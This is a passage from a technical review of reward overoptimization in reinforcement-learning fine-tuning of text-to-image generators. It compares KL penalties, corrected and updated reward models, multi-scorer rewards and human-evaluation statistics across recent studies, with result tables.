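Both rates ignore the size of a change, so a tiny gain on every score counts as much as a large one. An image that loses badly on one score and gains slightly on the others counts toward neither rate. The paper computes both rates with the same four reward models that its multi-reward method starts with. An exploit that inflates all four scores would therefore raise the Joint Domination Rate, so an independent check would have to use scorers from outside training.

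### Asking people

Human judgment is the closest available measure of true quality, but small studies leave wide margins of error. In a pairwise vote, a person chooses between two images made for the same prompt. With $n$ independent votes and a result near 50%, the 95% margin is about $98/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points. Each of Wang, Liang and colleagues' comparisons used 100 pairs, which gives a margin of about 10 points either way. Distinguishing a true win rate of 60% from an even split four times out of five takes about 190 votes, and distinguishing 55% takes about 780.

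In a best-of-several vote, people choose among more than two images. Chen and colleagues showed 20 people the output of five methods for 100 prompts, and their own method won 48% of the overall votes, compared with 20% expected by chance. This format identifies a clear winner efficiently but gives little information about the other methods. Two similar methods may split their supporters, and a method that is everyone's second choice gets no votes. If two methods each win 10% of 500 votes, only 100 votes help rank one against the other.

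Elo ratings combine pairwise votes among many generators, including pairs that nobody compared directly. The predicted chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the ratings. This is the Bradley-Terry model on another scale. A 100-point lead means a 64% win rate, but a 20-point lead means only 53%. Measuring the gap between two nearly equal generators to within 20 points takes about 1,200 independent direct votes. Elo also assumes that one number describes each generator's strength, so it hides cases where one is better at portraits and the other at lettering.

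None of these formats will reveal diversity collapse if people see only one image per method. In a second study, Chen and colleagues showed people sets of images and asked which method's set best reflected the requested variety without repetition.

The number of prompts matters more than the number of ratings. Suppose a method's true win rate averages $p$ but varies from prompt to prompt with standard deviation $\tau$. With $k$ prompts and $m$ ratings for each, the variance of the measured win rate is

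$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p) - \tau^2}{km}$$

If $p = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.2$, one rating on each of 600 prompts gives a 95% margin of 4 points. Thirty ratings on each of 20 prompts give a margin of 9.5 points, about the same as 106 independent votes would give. A measured win rate of 57% would therefore be good evidence of a real preference in the first study but weak evidence in the second. Even unlimited ratings on those 20 prompts would leave a margin of nearly 9 points, because the first term shrinks only when researchers add prompts.

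Results can vary widely between prompts. In Bhatnagar's study, people put the trained generator 37 points ahead on prompts that specified a position, such as one object left of another, and 2 points behind on the rest. Position prompts made up a fifth of the set. By those figures, a 20-prompt study would show an average lead of about 2 points if it included two position prompts and about 10 points if it included six.

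An earlier comparison on 80 of Bhatnagar's prompts found a gap of 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from an 8.8-point lead for the trained generator to a 6.3-point deficit. With all 398 prompts, the gap was 5.5 points and the interval excluded zero. Bhatnagar also hid which model made each image and had the same person judge both images for each prompt, so that a strict judge would affect both methods equally.

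### A fair test of a structured reward

A fair test changes only the reward and keeps the generator, optimizer and number of steps fixed, because differences in training can be mistaken for resistance to gaming. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, two methods trained the generator for 300 steps, while their own method and one other used 20. With HPSv2.1 as the reward, both 300-step runs lost variety on all four DivGenBench measures, while the 20-step runs beat the base model on seven of eight results. The shorter training could explain some of this difference, though the methods also differ in other ways.

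The test should report image quality throughout the run as well as at the best checkpoint. The best checkpoint shows the quality a developer could get by stopping at the right moment, and the full run shows how much quality would be lost by stopping late. Comparing rewards only at the final step could make one look worse simply because it peaked sooner. The main result should come from a different scorer than the one used to select the best checkpoint, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate quality.

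At least one judge should differ in kind from everything used in training, and its questions should cover qualities that neither reward measured. A diversity measure should compare several images for each prompt. People should also judge images from models trained on each reward, across several hundred prompts and without knowing which is which. They should judge images from both the best checkpoint and the end of training, because measuring how far quality fell between them requires votes at both points.

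## Training on a single preference score

A structured reward has to do better than training on a single preference score. That training does heavy damage without safeguards, but several methods limit the damage while keeping the reward a single number.

### Damage from one score

Chen and colleagues use the name "preference mode collapse" for the loss of variety under preference training. Their 300-step runs on HPSv2.1 used Flow-GRPO and, separately, DanceGRPO, another group-relative method. The proxy rose from 0.310 to 0.367 and 0.361. The run with the higher proxy score lost more variety on DivGenBench:

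| DivGenBench measure | Base model | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of faces (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Spread of layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| Spread of tones | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

Many of the images were overexposed, smooth and glossy. Prompts for different people produced nearly the same face, and prompts for dark or black-and-white pictures produced the usual bright look. The score from a held-out aesthetic predictor fell from 6.42 to 6.07 with DanceGRPO and to 5.89 with Flow-GRPO, and both methods lowered GenEval to 0.52. Scores from Q-Align, another quality scorer, rose slightly in both cases, so they would not have revealed the problem, but people noticed it. When 20 people voted on which of five models' image sets had the most variety of tone, the base model won 26.7% of the votes and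 the Flow-GRPO run won 7.7%.

The images become alike mostly late in training. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore and on HPSv3, and FLUX.1-dev on PickScore, and showed samples from past step 720. Without a KL penalty, a prompt for a cute young woman eventually gave almost the same expression and camera angle every time. FID between the trained and base models' images reached 56 for Stable Diffusion on PickScore and 34 on HPSv3. The main results omit the base model's own scores, so they show that the images drifted and became more alike, but not whether any held-out quality score fell.

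Liu and colleagues explain the late collapse by dividing the possible images for a prompt into kinds, such as frontal portraits and profiles. If kind $k$ has share $w_k$ and average reward $\bar r_k$, maximizing the reward changes the shares according to

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\Big)$$

Kinds of image that score above the overall average become more common, and the rest become rarer. The ratio between two kinds' shares of the output changes in proportion to $e^{(\bar r_1 - \bar r_2)t}$, where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_2$ are their average scores and $t$ is training time. If those averages stay fixed, even a tiny difference eventually eliminates the lower-scoring kind. For example, if a reward model scores frontal portraits slightly higher than profiles, training could eliminate profiles even if people like both.

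Training on a narrow task score does similar damage. *GARDO* reports two Flow-GRPO runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without a KL penalty, one trained for 600 steps on text legibility (OCR) and the other for 2,000 steps on GenEval. Neither reward is a preference score, so the runs are evidence about single rewards in general. The OCR run lowered scores on all five general-purpose metrics (an aesthetic predictor, PickScore, ImageReward, CLIP score and HPSv3) and reduced GenEval from 0.63 to 0.52. The GenEval run lowered four of the five and slightly raised CLIP score. Both runs reduced diversity, and the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds.

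### What a KL penalty costs

The usual remedy leaves the reward alone and penalizes the generator for moving away from the base model. For a reward $R$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result is

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose the base model draws two images equally often and the reward model overrates one of them by 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$ the trained generator would draw that image 2.7 times as often as the other, and at $\beta = 0.01$ about 22,000 times as often. A real improvement worth 0.1 would have the same effect, so a stronger penalty suppresses real gains as well as errors.

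*GARDO* measures this trade-off. It defines diversity as the average distance between the features of images generated for the same prompt. Its KL runs also omit the division by the group's standard deviation, but this omission alone made little difference.

| Run | Steps | Score trained on | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | OCR 0.58, GenEval 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
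| OCR, no penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 18.2 |
| OCR, KL penalty | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.3 |
| OCR, GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.6 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

An ordinary KL penalty thus kept both held-out preference scores above the base model's and preserved nearly all of the diversity. But after the same number of steps, lettering accuracy was 7 points lower and GenEval 14 points lower than without the penalty. A stronger penalty reduces accuracy further. In a separate test on counting objects, accuracy was 0.28 for the base model, 0.77 after training without a penalty, 0.56 with $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.41 with $\beta = 0.04$.

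In reported results for training on preference scores, a KL penalty removed between about a tenth and nearly nine tenths of the gain. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) lists Flow-GRPO results in which training on PickScore raised it from 22.34 to 23.41 without a penalty and to 23.31 with one. The penalized generator had a slightly higher ImageReward and a slightly lower aesthetic score. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from 21.70 and reached 22.82 with Flow-GRPO without a penalty, but only 21.84 with one. They note that a large coefficient restricts learning and a small one fails to prevent reward hacking. A weak result for "Flow-GRPO with KL" may therefore reflect a badly chosen coefficient, so a comparison needs to try several.

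A KL penalty can also become less protective with more training. When *GARDO* used DiffusionNFT with a KL penalty, GenEval rose from 0.72 after 400 steps to 0.90 after 1,200, while HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 and ImageReward from 1.14 to 0.89. After 1,200 steps, those two scores were still above the base model's (9.70 and 0.83), but PickScore was 21.96 and the aesthetic score was 4.55, both below the base model's (22.40 and 5.07).

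The penalty may also act at the wrong moments. At each denoising step it measures

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \bar x_\theta - \bar x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}$$

where $\bar x_\theta$ and $\bar x_{\text{base}}$ are the two models' average next images, $\Delta t$ is the step size and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of noise added. The noise is greatest early on. If $\sigma_t$ is three times as large at an early step as at a late one, the same shift costs a ninth as much there. Yet Liu and colleagues found that the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the variety among images, which they measured by letting images share more or fewer of their early steps.

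DiverseGRPO drops the division by $\sigma_t^2$ and applies the penalty only to the first four steps. It also adds a bonus for rarity, sorting the $N$ images for a prompt into clusters by visual similarity and giving each image in a cluster of $n$ a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{N/n}$. In a group of 16, that factor is 2 for each image in a cluster of four and 1.15 for each in a cluster of twelve. Across the three pairings of generator and reward, diversity was 14–19% higher than with plain Flow-GRPO, at equal or slightly better quality scores. The diversity measure uses DreamSim, the same similarity network that forms the clusters, but FID to the base model's images also improved by 9–23%. The comparison runs had no KL penalty, because it slowed their improvement too much, so the results do not show how DiverseGRPO compares with an ordinary penalty.

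Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, compare their methods with KL-penalized training at matched reward, using GenEval and OCR as rewards. They object that a KL penalty restricts how the generator removes noise rather than the set of images it produces, which is what matters. They keep the penalty and add a term to each image's reward that depends on the other images. In one version, an image loses reward for resembling the average of its group. Their methods produced up to 29% more diversity than KL-penalized training and up to 12% less drift from the base model. One version reached 0.96 on OCR with 17% more diversity and 1% more training time. *iADD* (2026) reports that a KL penalty reduced reward exploitation but balanced reward and diversity less well than its own method, which used no KL penalty.

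### Penalizing only suspect images

GARDO tries to avoid the drawbacks of a KL penalty by applying it only to images whose reward looks wrong. It gives each image a suspicion score, which is the share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy reward minus its average share on two other scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. An image that beats 90% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 40% on the others gets a score of 0.55. At first, only the 10% of images with the highest suspicion scores receive the penalty, and GARDO then adjusts that percentage during training.

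The method also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator, at least every 100 steps and sooner if the two drift apart. This prevents an outdated reference from holding back learning. But the penalty then no longer measures distance from the base model, so it would not prevent a slow drift that scores well on all three scorers.

GARDO's last component protects variety by multiplying each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. A good image at a distance of 0.3 keeps 30% of its advantage, while a near-copy at 0.02 keeps 2%. Negative advantages don't change, so a bad image isn't rewarded for being unusual.

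In the table, GARDO learned the task about as fast as unpenalized training, with far less harm to the held-out scores. Its advantage over a KL penalty is mainly speed. On both tasks, the KL penalty gave higher HPSv3 and PickScore but a lower task score. The case for GARDO is stronger with DiffusionNFT, where it reached 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3 in 400 steps, compared with 0.90 and 10.04 for the KL-penalized run after 1,200 steps. But diversity in that GARDO run fell by a third, from 21.8 to 14.6.

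Some of the reported metrics are not fully independent of the training method. *GARDO* lists the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward among its "unseen" metrics even though the gate uses both, so HPSv3, PickScore and CLIP score are the better checks. The diversity measure also uses the same feature network as the diversity weights. One further test did use a preference score, HPSv2, as the reward. In that test, on FLUX.1-dev, GARDO scored better on held-out scorers than both KL-penalized Flow-GRPO and the base model.

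### Correcting the score itself

Chen and colleagues leave the penalty aside and change the reward. HPSv2.1 turns the prompt and the image into vectors and scores how closely they point in the same direction. The researchers noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy image, which suggested that a shift in the prompt's vector could offset the bias toward gloss. Their method learns the shift instead of relying on a hand-picked word. For a prompt vector $e$ and a learned vector $b$, it computes

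$$e_{\pm} = \text{normalize}(e \pm b), \qquad \tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

with $\omega = 1.5$, and scores the image against $\tilde e$ instead of $e$. Training first freezes the generator and spends 3,000 steps finding the $b$ that gives its images the highest corrected scores. It then freezes $b$ and trains the generator on the corrected score, which is still one number.

The first stage maximizes the scores of the untrained generator's images, so $b$ probably points toward features those images share. If so, the correction works partly by keeping the generator close to the base model, much as a KL penalty does, and not only by removing a bias.

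The main comparison mixed runs of 20 and 300 steps, so a better test kept DanceGRPO's own settings and changed only the reward. The last column of the table shows a DanceGRPO run trained on a simple two-part reward that combines HPSv2.1 and CLIP.

| Measure | Base model | HPSv2.1 | HPSv2.1, corrected | HPSv2.1 and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.319 | 0.333 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.42 | 6.07 | 6.35 | 6.03 |
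| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.664 | 1.677 | 1.520 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.641 | 0.581 |
| Similarity of faces (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.278 | 0.252 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.205 | 0.108 |
| Spread of layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.604 | 0.523 |
| Spread of tones | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.437 | 0.344 |

The correction restored most of the lost quality and raised variety slightly above the base model's, but it also removed more than four fifths of the gain in HPSv2.1. Aesthetic score and GenEval ended just below the base model's scores and ImageReward ended just above, so the run did little to harm or improve results on these measures.

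The corrected score also did better than the two-part reward on eight of ten measures that neither run trained on. This is the closest thing to a direct test of a repaired single score against a structured one, but it is limited because the two-part reward only summed two related CLIP-based scorers and no human ratings compared the two runs. Adding CLIP also helped Flow-GRPO more than DanceGRPO, raising Flow-GRPO's GenEval from 0.52 to 0.64 and its style coverage from 0.044 to 0.133, but the researchers did not try the corrected reward with Flow-GRPO. The two remedies are also compatible, since the researchers' own 20-step method had a higher aesthetic score and GenEval when CLIP was part of the reward.

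### Updating the reward during training

A fixed reward model has fixed weaknesses, which training has plenty of time to find. Mao and colleagues therefore update PickScore as the generator improves. They collect eight reference images per prompt from Qwen-Image, another generator. Whenever the trained generator's average score exceeds the references' average, they take this as a sign of reward hacking and retrain the last two layers of PickScore's image network to minimize

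$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log R(x_{\text{ref}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - R(x_{\text{gen}})\big)\big]$$

This raises the scores of reference images $x_{\text{ref}}$ and lowers those of generated images $x_{\text{gen}}$. An exploit that distinguishes the generated images from the references soon stops producing high scores.

After 1,000 iterations on Stable Diffusion 3, the new method and plain Flow-GRPO scored almost the same on the original PickScore (22.78 and 22.82), but expert raters preferred the new method's image quality in 70% of comparisons. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is at most about 10 points, so the preference is larger than sampling error. This is good evidence that training on a single score can do much less damage at the same level of reward. The new method still did some damage, because raters found its image quality worse than the untrained base model's, although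 they preferred its aesthetics 72.6% of the time.

The study's other main figure, an 85.3% win rate for aesthetics with OCR as the reward, is also measured against Flow-GRPO, not the base model. An OCR score follows fixed rules and cannot be retrained in this way, so Mao and colleagues used a different technique, adding a second reward term for each image's CLIP similarity to a reference image. Because this reward has two parts, the result supports adding a second judgment more than repairing a single score.

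In a third version, the reward model is a small classifier on top of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. The classifier learns to tell reference images from generated ones, and scores both the whole image and random patches of it. Raters preferred this version to PickScore-trained Flow-GRPO on image quality in 93.5% of comparisons, and to the base model on aesthetics in 72.4%.

Reference images give all these versions information that ordinary preference training lacks. Some of the gain may come from imitating Qwen-Image, and a fair comparison would give the competing method the same images. Imitation probably doesn't explain all of the gain, since raters preferred the DINO version to supervised fine-tuning more than 70% of the time on both aesthetics and quality.

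### Few tests against a regularized score

Given these results, a structured reward that beats an unregularized preference score has not been shown to beat a well-regularized one, because a KL penalty or a corrected score might have prevented the same damage.

Existing comparisons rarely settle whether structured rewards resist overoptimization better than scalar scores. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) report better benchmark results from a learned rubric than from HPSv3 or PickScore alone, but they do not say in the main text whether those baselines had a KL penalty. Ban and colleagues, in their work on preference and rubric rewards, use a training objective with no KL term. Hong and colleagues' single-reward runs mainly show the damage from overoptimization.

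Two of the studies above also trained on combined rewards for comparison, but neither shows whether this reduced overoptimization, because they report no held-out scores or human ratings for the combined rewards. In *GARDO*, a weighted sum of OCR, aesthetic score and ImageReward improved text rendering more slowly than the GARDO method did. Mao and colleagues combined PickScore with OCR and got 0.91 on OCR but only 21.60 on PickScore, just below the base model's score.

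Apart from the small test with HPSv2.1 and CLIP, no published study appears to compare a structured reward with a well-regularized preference score by training the same generator on each and evaluating the results on held-out measures. None appears to make this comparison with human ratings, or with a checklist, a reasoning judge or region-level scores as the structured reward.

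## Adding separate scorers for separate qualities

The simplest structured reward adds up the scores from several independent scorers, such as a preference model that rates how an image looks and an object detector that checks what it contains. In experiments so far, this has helped mainly when one of the scorers responded to the specific flaw that overoptimization produced.

### Training on one scorer and on two

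Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image token by token instead of denoising it, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards. The rewards were HPS, Grounding DINO, an alignment judge, and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO is a detector that locates the objects named in a text, and the alignment judge is a VLM fine-tuned to decide whether an image matches its prompt.

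Each single reward improved the scores that resembled it and lowered others. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score but lowered the detector's and the alignment judge's scores. The HPS run's metrics began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or the alignment judge steadily raised the trained score but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, an image-quality scorer. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (another measure of how well an image matches its prompt) did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards. PickScore did not rise even in the HPS run, although HPS is also a preference score.

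The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains, but it did not remove the oversaturated colours or the deformed objects. Hong and colleagues attribute the oversaturation to training that still favoured gains in HPS.

### Why the sum still rewarded deformed objects

A detector reward depends on whether the requested objects are recognizable and in the right place. A bent tennis racket is still recognizable, so it can get the same reward as a straight one. HPS responds to overall appeal, which a bent racket may hardly affect.

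One of Hong and colleagues' examples shows the scores side by side. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", they compared a clean image with one that contained visible artifacts:

| Scorer | Clean image | Flawed image |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.227 | 0.290 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Alignment judge | 0.603 | 1.000 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.788 | 0.438 |

Each of the first three scorers rates the flawed image as high as the clean one or higher, so combining them with any positive weights would not rank the clean image higher. The dominance rule would also fail, because it would count the flawed image as better. Only ArtifactReward, which Hong and colleagues built to detect such flaws, scores the clean image higher.

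This example is not unusual. The table shows how seven scorers did on Hong and colleagues' 202 human-labelled pairs. A tie counts as half right in the accuracy figures.

| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Alignment judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
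| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

The scorers fail in different ways. HPS never ties but is close to random, while Grounding DINO usually gives both images the same score. UnifiedReward was right on 78% of the pairs it scored differently, almost as often as ArtifactReward (81%). But it tied on 92 pairs, compared with only two for ArtifactReward, and a scorer does nothing to discourage the flaw when it gives both images the same score.

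### Building a scorer for one flaw

ArtifactReward needs no new network and only about 200 labelled images. Hong and colleagues began by asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a small open VLM, whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts. They then improved this prompt automatically. In each round, a language model reviews images that the VLM misjudges with the current prompt, explains the errors and rewrites the prompt. The procedure keeps the prompts that best predict the labels. One resulting prompt lists irregular lighting, odd object placement and blending errors, and tells the VLM to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

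The reward is the VLM's relative probability of answering "no", meaning that it finds no artifacts:

$$R_{\text{artifact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Using the probability preserves information that a yes/no answer would discard. In the SalArt-VQA test, another small Qwen model almost never labeled a flawed image as flawed. Such a model could still rank images if it were slightly less confident about the flawed ones.

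The 0.80 accuracy may be optimistic because the paper does not make clear whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used to write the prompt. ArtifactReward also preferred the flawed image in 39 pairs. Training against it could therefore favour the kinds of deformity it misses.

### What each added scorer changed

Hong and colleagues tested the trained models on WISE, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows their results for Janus-Pro-7B on a scale from 0 to 1. T2I-R1 is an earlier training method that combines four scorers: HPS, Grounding DINO, the alignment judge and a model that answers questions about images.

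| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.4685 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.4514 |
| HPS, ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.4881 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.4689 |
| Grounding DINO, ArtifactReward | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 | 0.4935 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.5161 |
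| HPS, Grounding DINO, ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 | 0.5225 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.466 | 0.593 | 0.673 | 0.5157 |
| T2I-R1, ArtifactReward | 0.495 | 0.645 | 0.600 | 0.5352 |

Training on HPS alone produced more attractive but less realistic images, and its total score fell below the base model's. Combining HPS with the detector beat either reward alone on all three ratings, which is evidence that a second scorer can limit the damage from the first. The detector directly measures the presence and arrangement of objects, which got worse under HPS alone.

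Generator size also matters. With the one-billion-parameter version, HPS alone raised all three ratings and increased the total from 0.278 to 0.359. A weak generator may have enough room for real improvement that the same reward does no net harm on this benchmark.

Adding more general scorers seems to bring little benefit. T2I-R1 uses two more scorers than the combination of HPS and Grounding DINO, but its total score is almost the same. This comparison is imperfect because T2I-R1 also trains the model to reason about the picture before drawing it. Adding ArtifactReward, however, raised realism in every setting, by 0.05 for T2I-R1 and by 0.19 for HPS alone. These results suggest that what an added scorer detects matters more than the number of scorers.

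Adding ArtifactReward to HPS and Grounding DINO raised realism by 0.077 but lowered aesthetics by 0.088, although aesthetics stayed above the base model's level. Realism has twice the weight of aesthetics in the WISE total, so the total still rose, but only by 0.006, which is probably too small to be meaningful on 1,000 prompts. Hong and colleagues regard the lower aesthetic score as an expected result of less exaggerated colour.

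No people rated the trained models' images. GPT-4o's realism rating also measures much the same quality as ArtifactReward's question, so it may favour models trained on that reward. The gain was less consistent on LMM4LMM, a benchmark with two fine-tuned judges. Adding ArtifactReward raised the HPS-trained model's total from 0.956 to 0.973, but the total for the model trained on HPS and Grounding DINO stayed at about 1.015.

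### Detector rewards and empty backgrounds

GenEval also relies on a detector and does not reward scenery. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained Stable Diffusion models with GenEval as the reward. The generators often drew the right objects but simplified or omitted the background, sometimes very early in training. An empty background does not lower the score and may make the objects easier to detect.

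Adding HPS produced richer scenes and more natural compositions while keeping the requested objects. But Liang and colleagues found that HPS only delayed and reduced the reward gaming. With long enough training, the shortcuts could still take over, so they also recommend early stopping.

The delay may come partly from slower optimization. In a related experiment, they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP together, drawing equal numbers of prompts from the three rewards' datasets. After 300 iterations, every score was lower than in a run devoted to that reward:

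| Score | Base model | Trained on this reward alone | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.201 | 0.976 | 0.924 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.175 | 0.364 | 0.313 |
| CLIP | 0.228 | 0.303 | 0.277 |

The base scores are low because the researchers switched off classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making images follow the prompt more closely. Some of the improvement may therefore be quality that guidance would otherwise have provided.

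A fair test would compare images from the single-reward and combined runs at the same GenEval score. Liang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a KL penalty, found similar gaming at similar rewards with and without it, and concluded that the penalty mainly slows training. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, however, a KL penalty preserved quality and diversity at a similar reward. Liang and colleagues report no equal-score comparison for the added HPS reward. Their evidence on gaming consists of example images, without held-out scores or human ratings, so it cannot show whether adding HPS reduces gaming at a given GenEval score or only slows the rise in that score.

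### When one scorer dominates the sum

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* tested combinations of four scorers on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, a fast generator that uses four denoising steps. The table gives the percentage of images that scored higher than the base model's on each scorer. The last column gives the joint collapse rate, the percentage that scored lower on all four.

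| Training reward | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT | 57.0 | 36.8 | 47.1 | 48.7 | 10.2 |
| HP | 52.5 | 90.3 | 44.3 | 57.3 | 4.1 |
| CLIP | 49.0 | 47.1 | 52.6 | 46.8 | 9.1 |
| HPS | 50.1 | 41.7 | 37.1 | 88.3 | 3.1 |
| All four, equal weights | 51.1 | 52.1 | 47.4 | 83.0 | 3.2 |
| All four, ICT and HP weighted fourfold | 52.0 | 57.2 | 44.1 | 79.9 | 3.7 |
| Pareto-guided method | 56.4 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 61.7 | 2.4 |

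With equal weights, the generator improved mainly on HPS. Including the other scorers prevented most of the losses that HPS training caused on HP and CLIP, but their scores hardly rose. Giving ICT and HP four times the weight of the others changed little, and HPS still improved on 80% of images.

Differences in scale explain part of this. Among 50 images for the same prompt, HP scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.001, compared with 0.06–0.09 for ICT. With equal weights, even a change in HP that was large relative to its usual variation therefore barely affected the total, although HP was the scorer that best predicted human choices. Its small scale matters little when HP is the only reward, because the optimizer adjusts the size of its steps.

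The equal-weight sum had a collapse rate of 3.2%, compared with 3.1% for HPS alone, which gives little support to the idea that more scorers prevent gaming. But the collapse rate is a poor measure of damage in these runs. HPS training raised HPS on 88% of images, so at most 12% could get worse on all four scores, however bad they looked. The ICT and CLIP runs barely raised their own scores, so more of their images could get worse on all four. The table also uses each baseline's best checkpoint, so it does not show how far quality would fall with longer training.

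Human votes are more informative. People preferred the Pareto-guided method to a four-scorer sum in 80% of comparisons, and to the generator without reward training in 76%. If preferences are roughly consistent across these comparisons, training on the four-scorer sum did not improve the generator.

### Weak scorers and the benefit of removing them

An earlier version of the paper, *Strong Reward Only*, concludes that using several rewards does not inherently prevent hacking and that the result depends on how reliable the reward models are. The later version classifies scorers as strong or weak by how often they predict human choices. CLIP was right 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP about 88% each.

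This ranking is not fully independent. The two strong scorers and one of the two datasets used to measure accuracy come from *Enhancing Reward Models for High-Quality Image Generation* (2025), which has the same first author. Higher accuracy on human choices also did not consistently mean a lower collapse rate, since ICT was one of the strong scorers but had the highest rate.

The training history gives clearer evidence that more scorers do not prevent gaming. The Pareto-guided method began with all four scorers, and GPT-4o checked sample images every 100 steps for the typical faults of each. At step 200, with all four still in the reward, it found oversaturation, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes, and attributed them to HPS. The system removed HPS from the reward and returned to step 100. At step 600 it removed CLIP because of pixelated textures and lost detail. Training finished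 on ICT and HP alone.

It is less certain that GPT-4o identified the right scorer as the cause. In a separate analysis of one prompt, human experts attributed the reward hacking from step 200 onward to HPS. But the average HPS score fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500, while the average ICT score rose from 0.784 to 0.866. An exploited score would normally rise, so ICT may have contributed to the problem.

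Removing suspect scorers nevertheless seems to have helped. Without the GPT-4o checks, the first stage of the method left 7.2% of images worse on all four scores and 7.4% better on all four. With the checks, 4.3% were worse and 14.9% were better. As with ArtifactReward, the improvement came from a judge that checked for particular faults, but here the judge controlled which scorers stayed in the reward and did not add a score of its own, so the generator was not trained directly on the judge's output.

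The paper also attributes hacking to using one target for every prompt. The highest score a good image can reach varies between prompts, so a shared target may push some images past the point where a higher score means a better image. The paper proposes a separate target for each prompt, estimated from 50 images. Separate targets alone did little to reduce collapse. A weighted sum that used them had a joint collapse rate of 3.5%, within the 2.6–3.7% range of ordinary weighted sums.

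### Four specialized rewards in a production model

*WeLM-Image* (2026), a technical report from Tencent's WeChat Vision team, describes an image generator trained with DiffusionNFT on four separate VLM rewards. One uses a rubric to check the image against the prompt, and the others score aesthetics, text rendering and visual naturalness.

Three of the four rewards target specific flaws. The aesthetic reward includes a detector for deformed structures, which the team built because general-purpose VLMs were poor at recognizing them. But a VLM could locate and explain a deformity in an image when told its rough type, and the team used those explanations to train the detector. The naturalness reward penalizes plastic-looking textures, repeated small patterns and implausibly uniform lighting.

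The text-rendering reward uses a model trained to find missing strokes, blurred characters and other malformed lettering. It penalizes only malformed lettering when text is optional for a prompt, and any lettering when text does not belong in the picture. These penalties directly discourage the unrequested garbled text that Ban and colleagues saw some reward models encourage.

The training method normalizes each reward separately within a group of images before combining them. This would prevent the scale problem that left HP with almost no influence, but if every image in a group has nearly the same naturalness score, meaningless differences in that score could count as much as large differences in prompt matching. Training uses prompts on which the combined reward varies enough, but an individual reward could still barely vary on those prompts.

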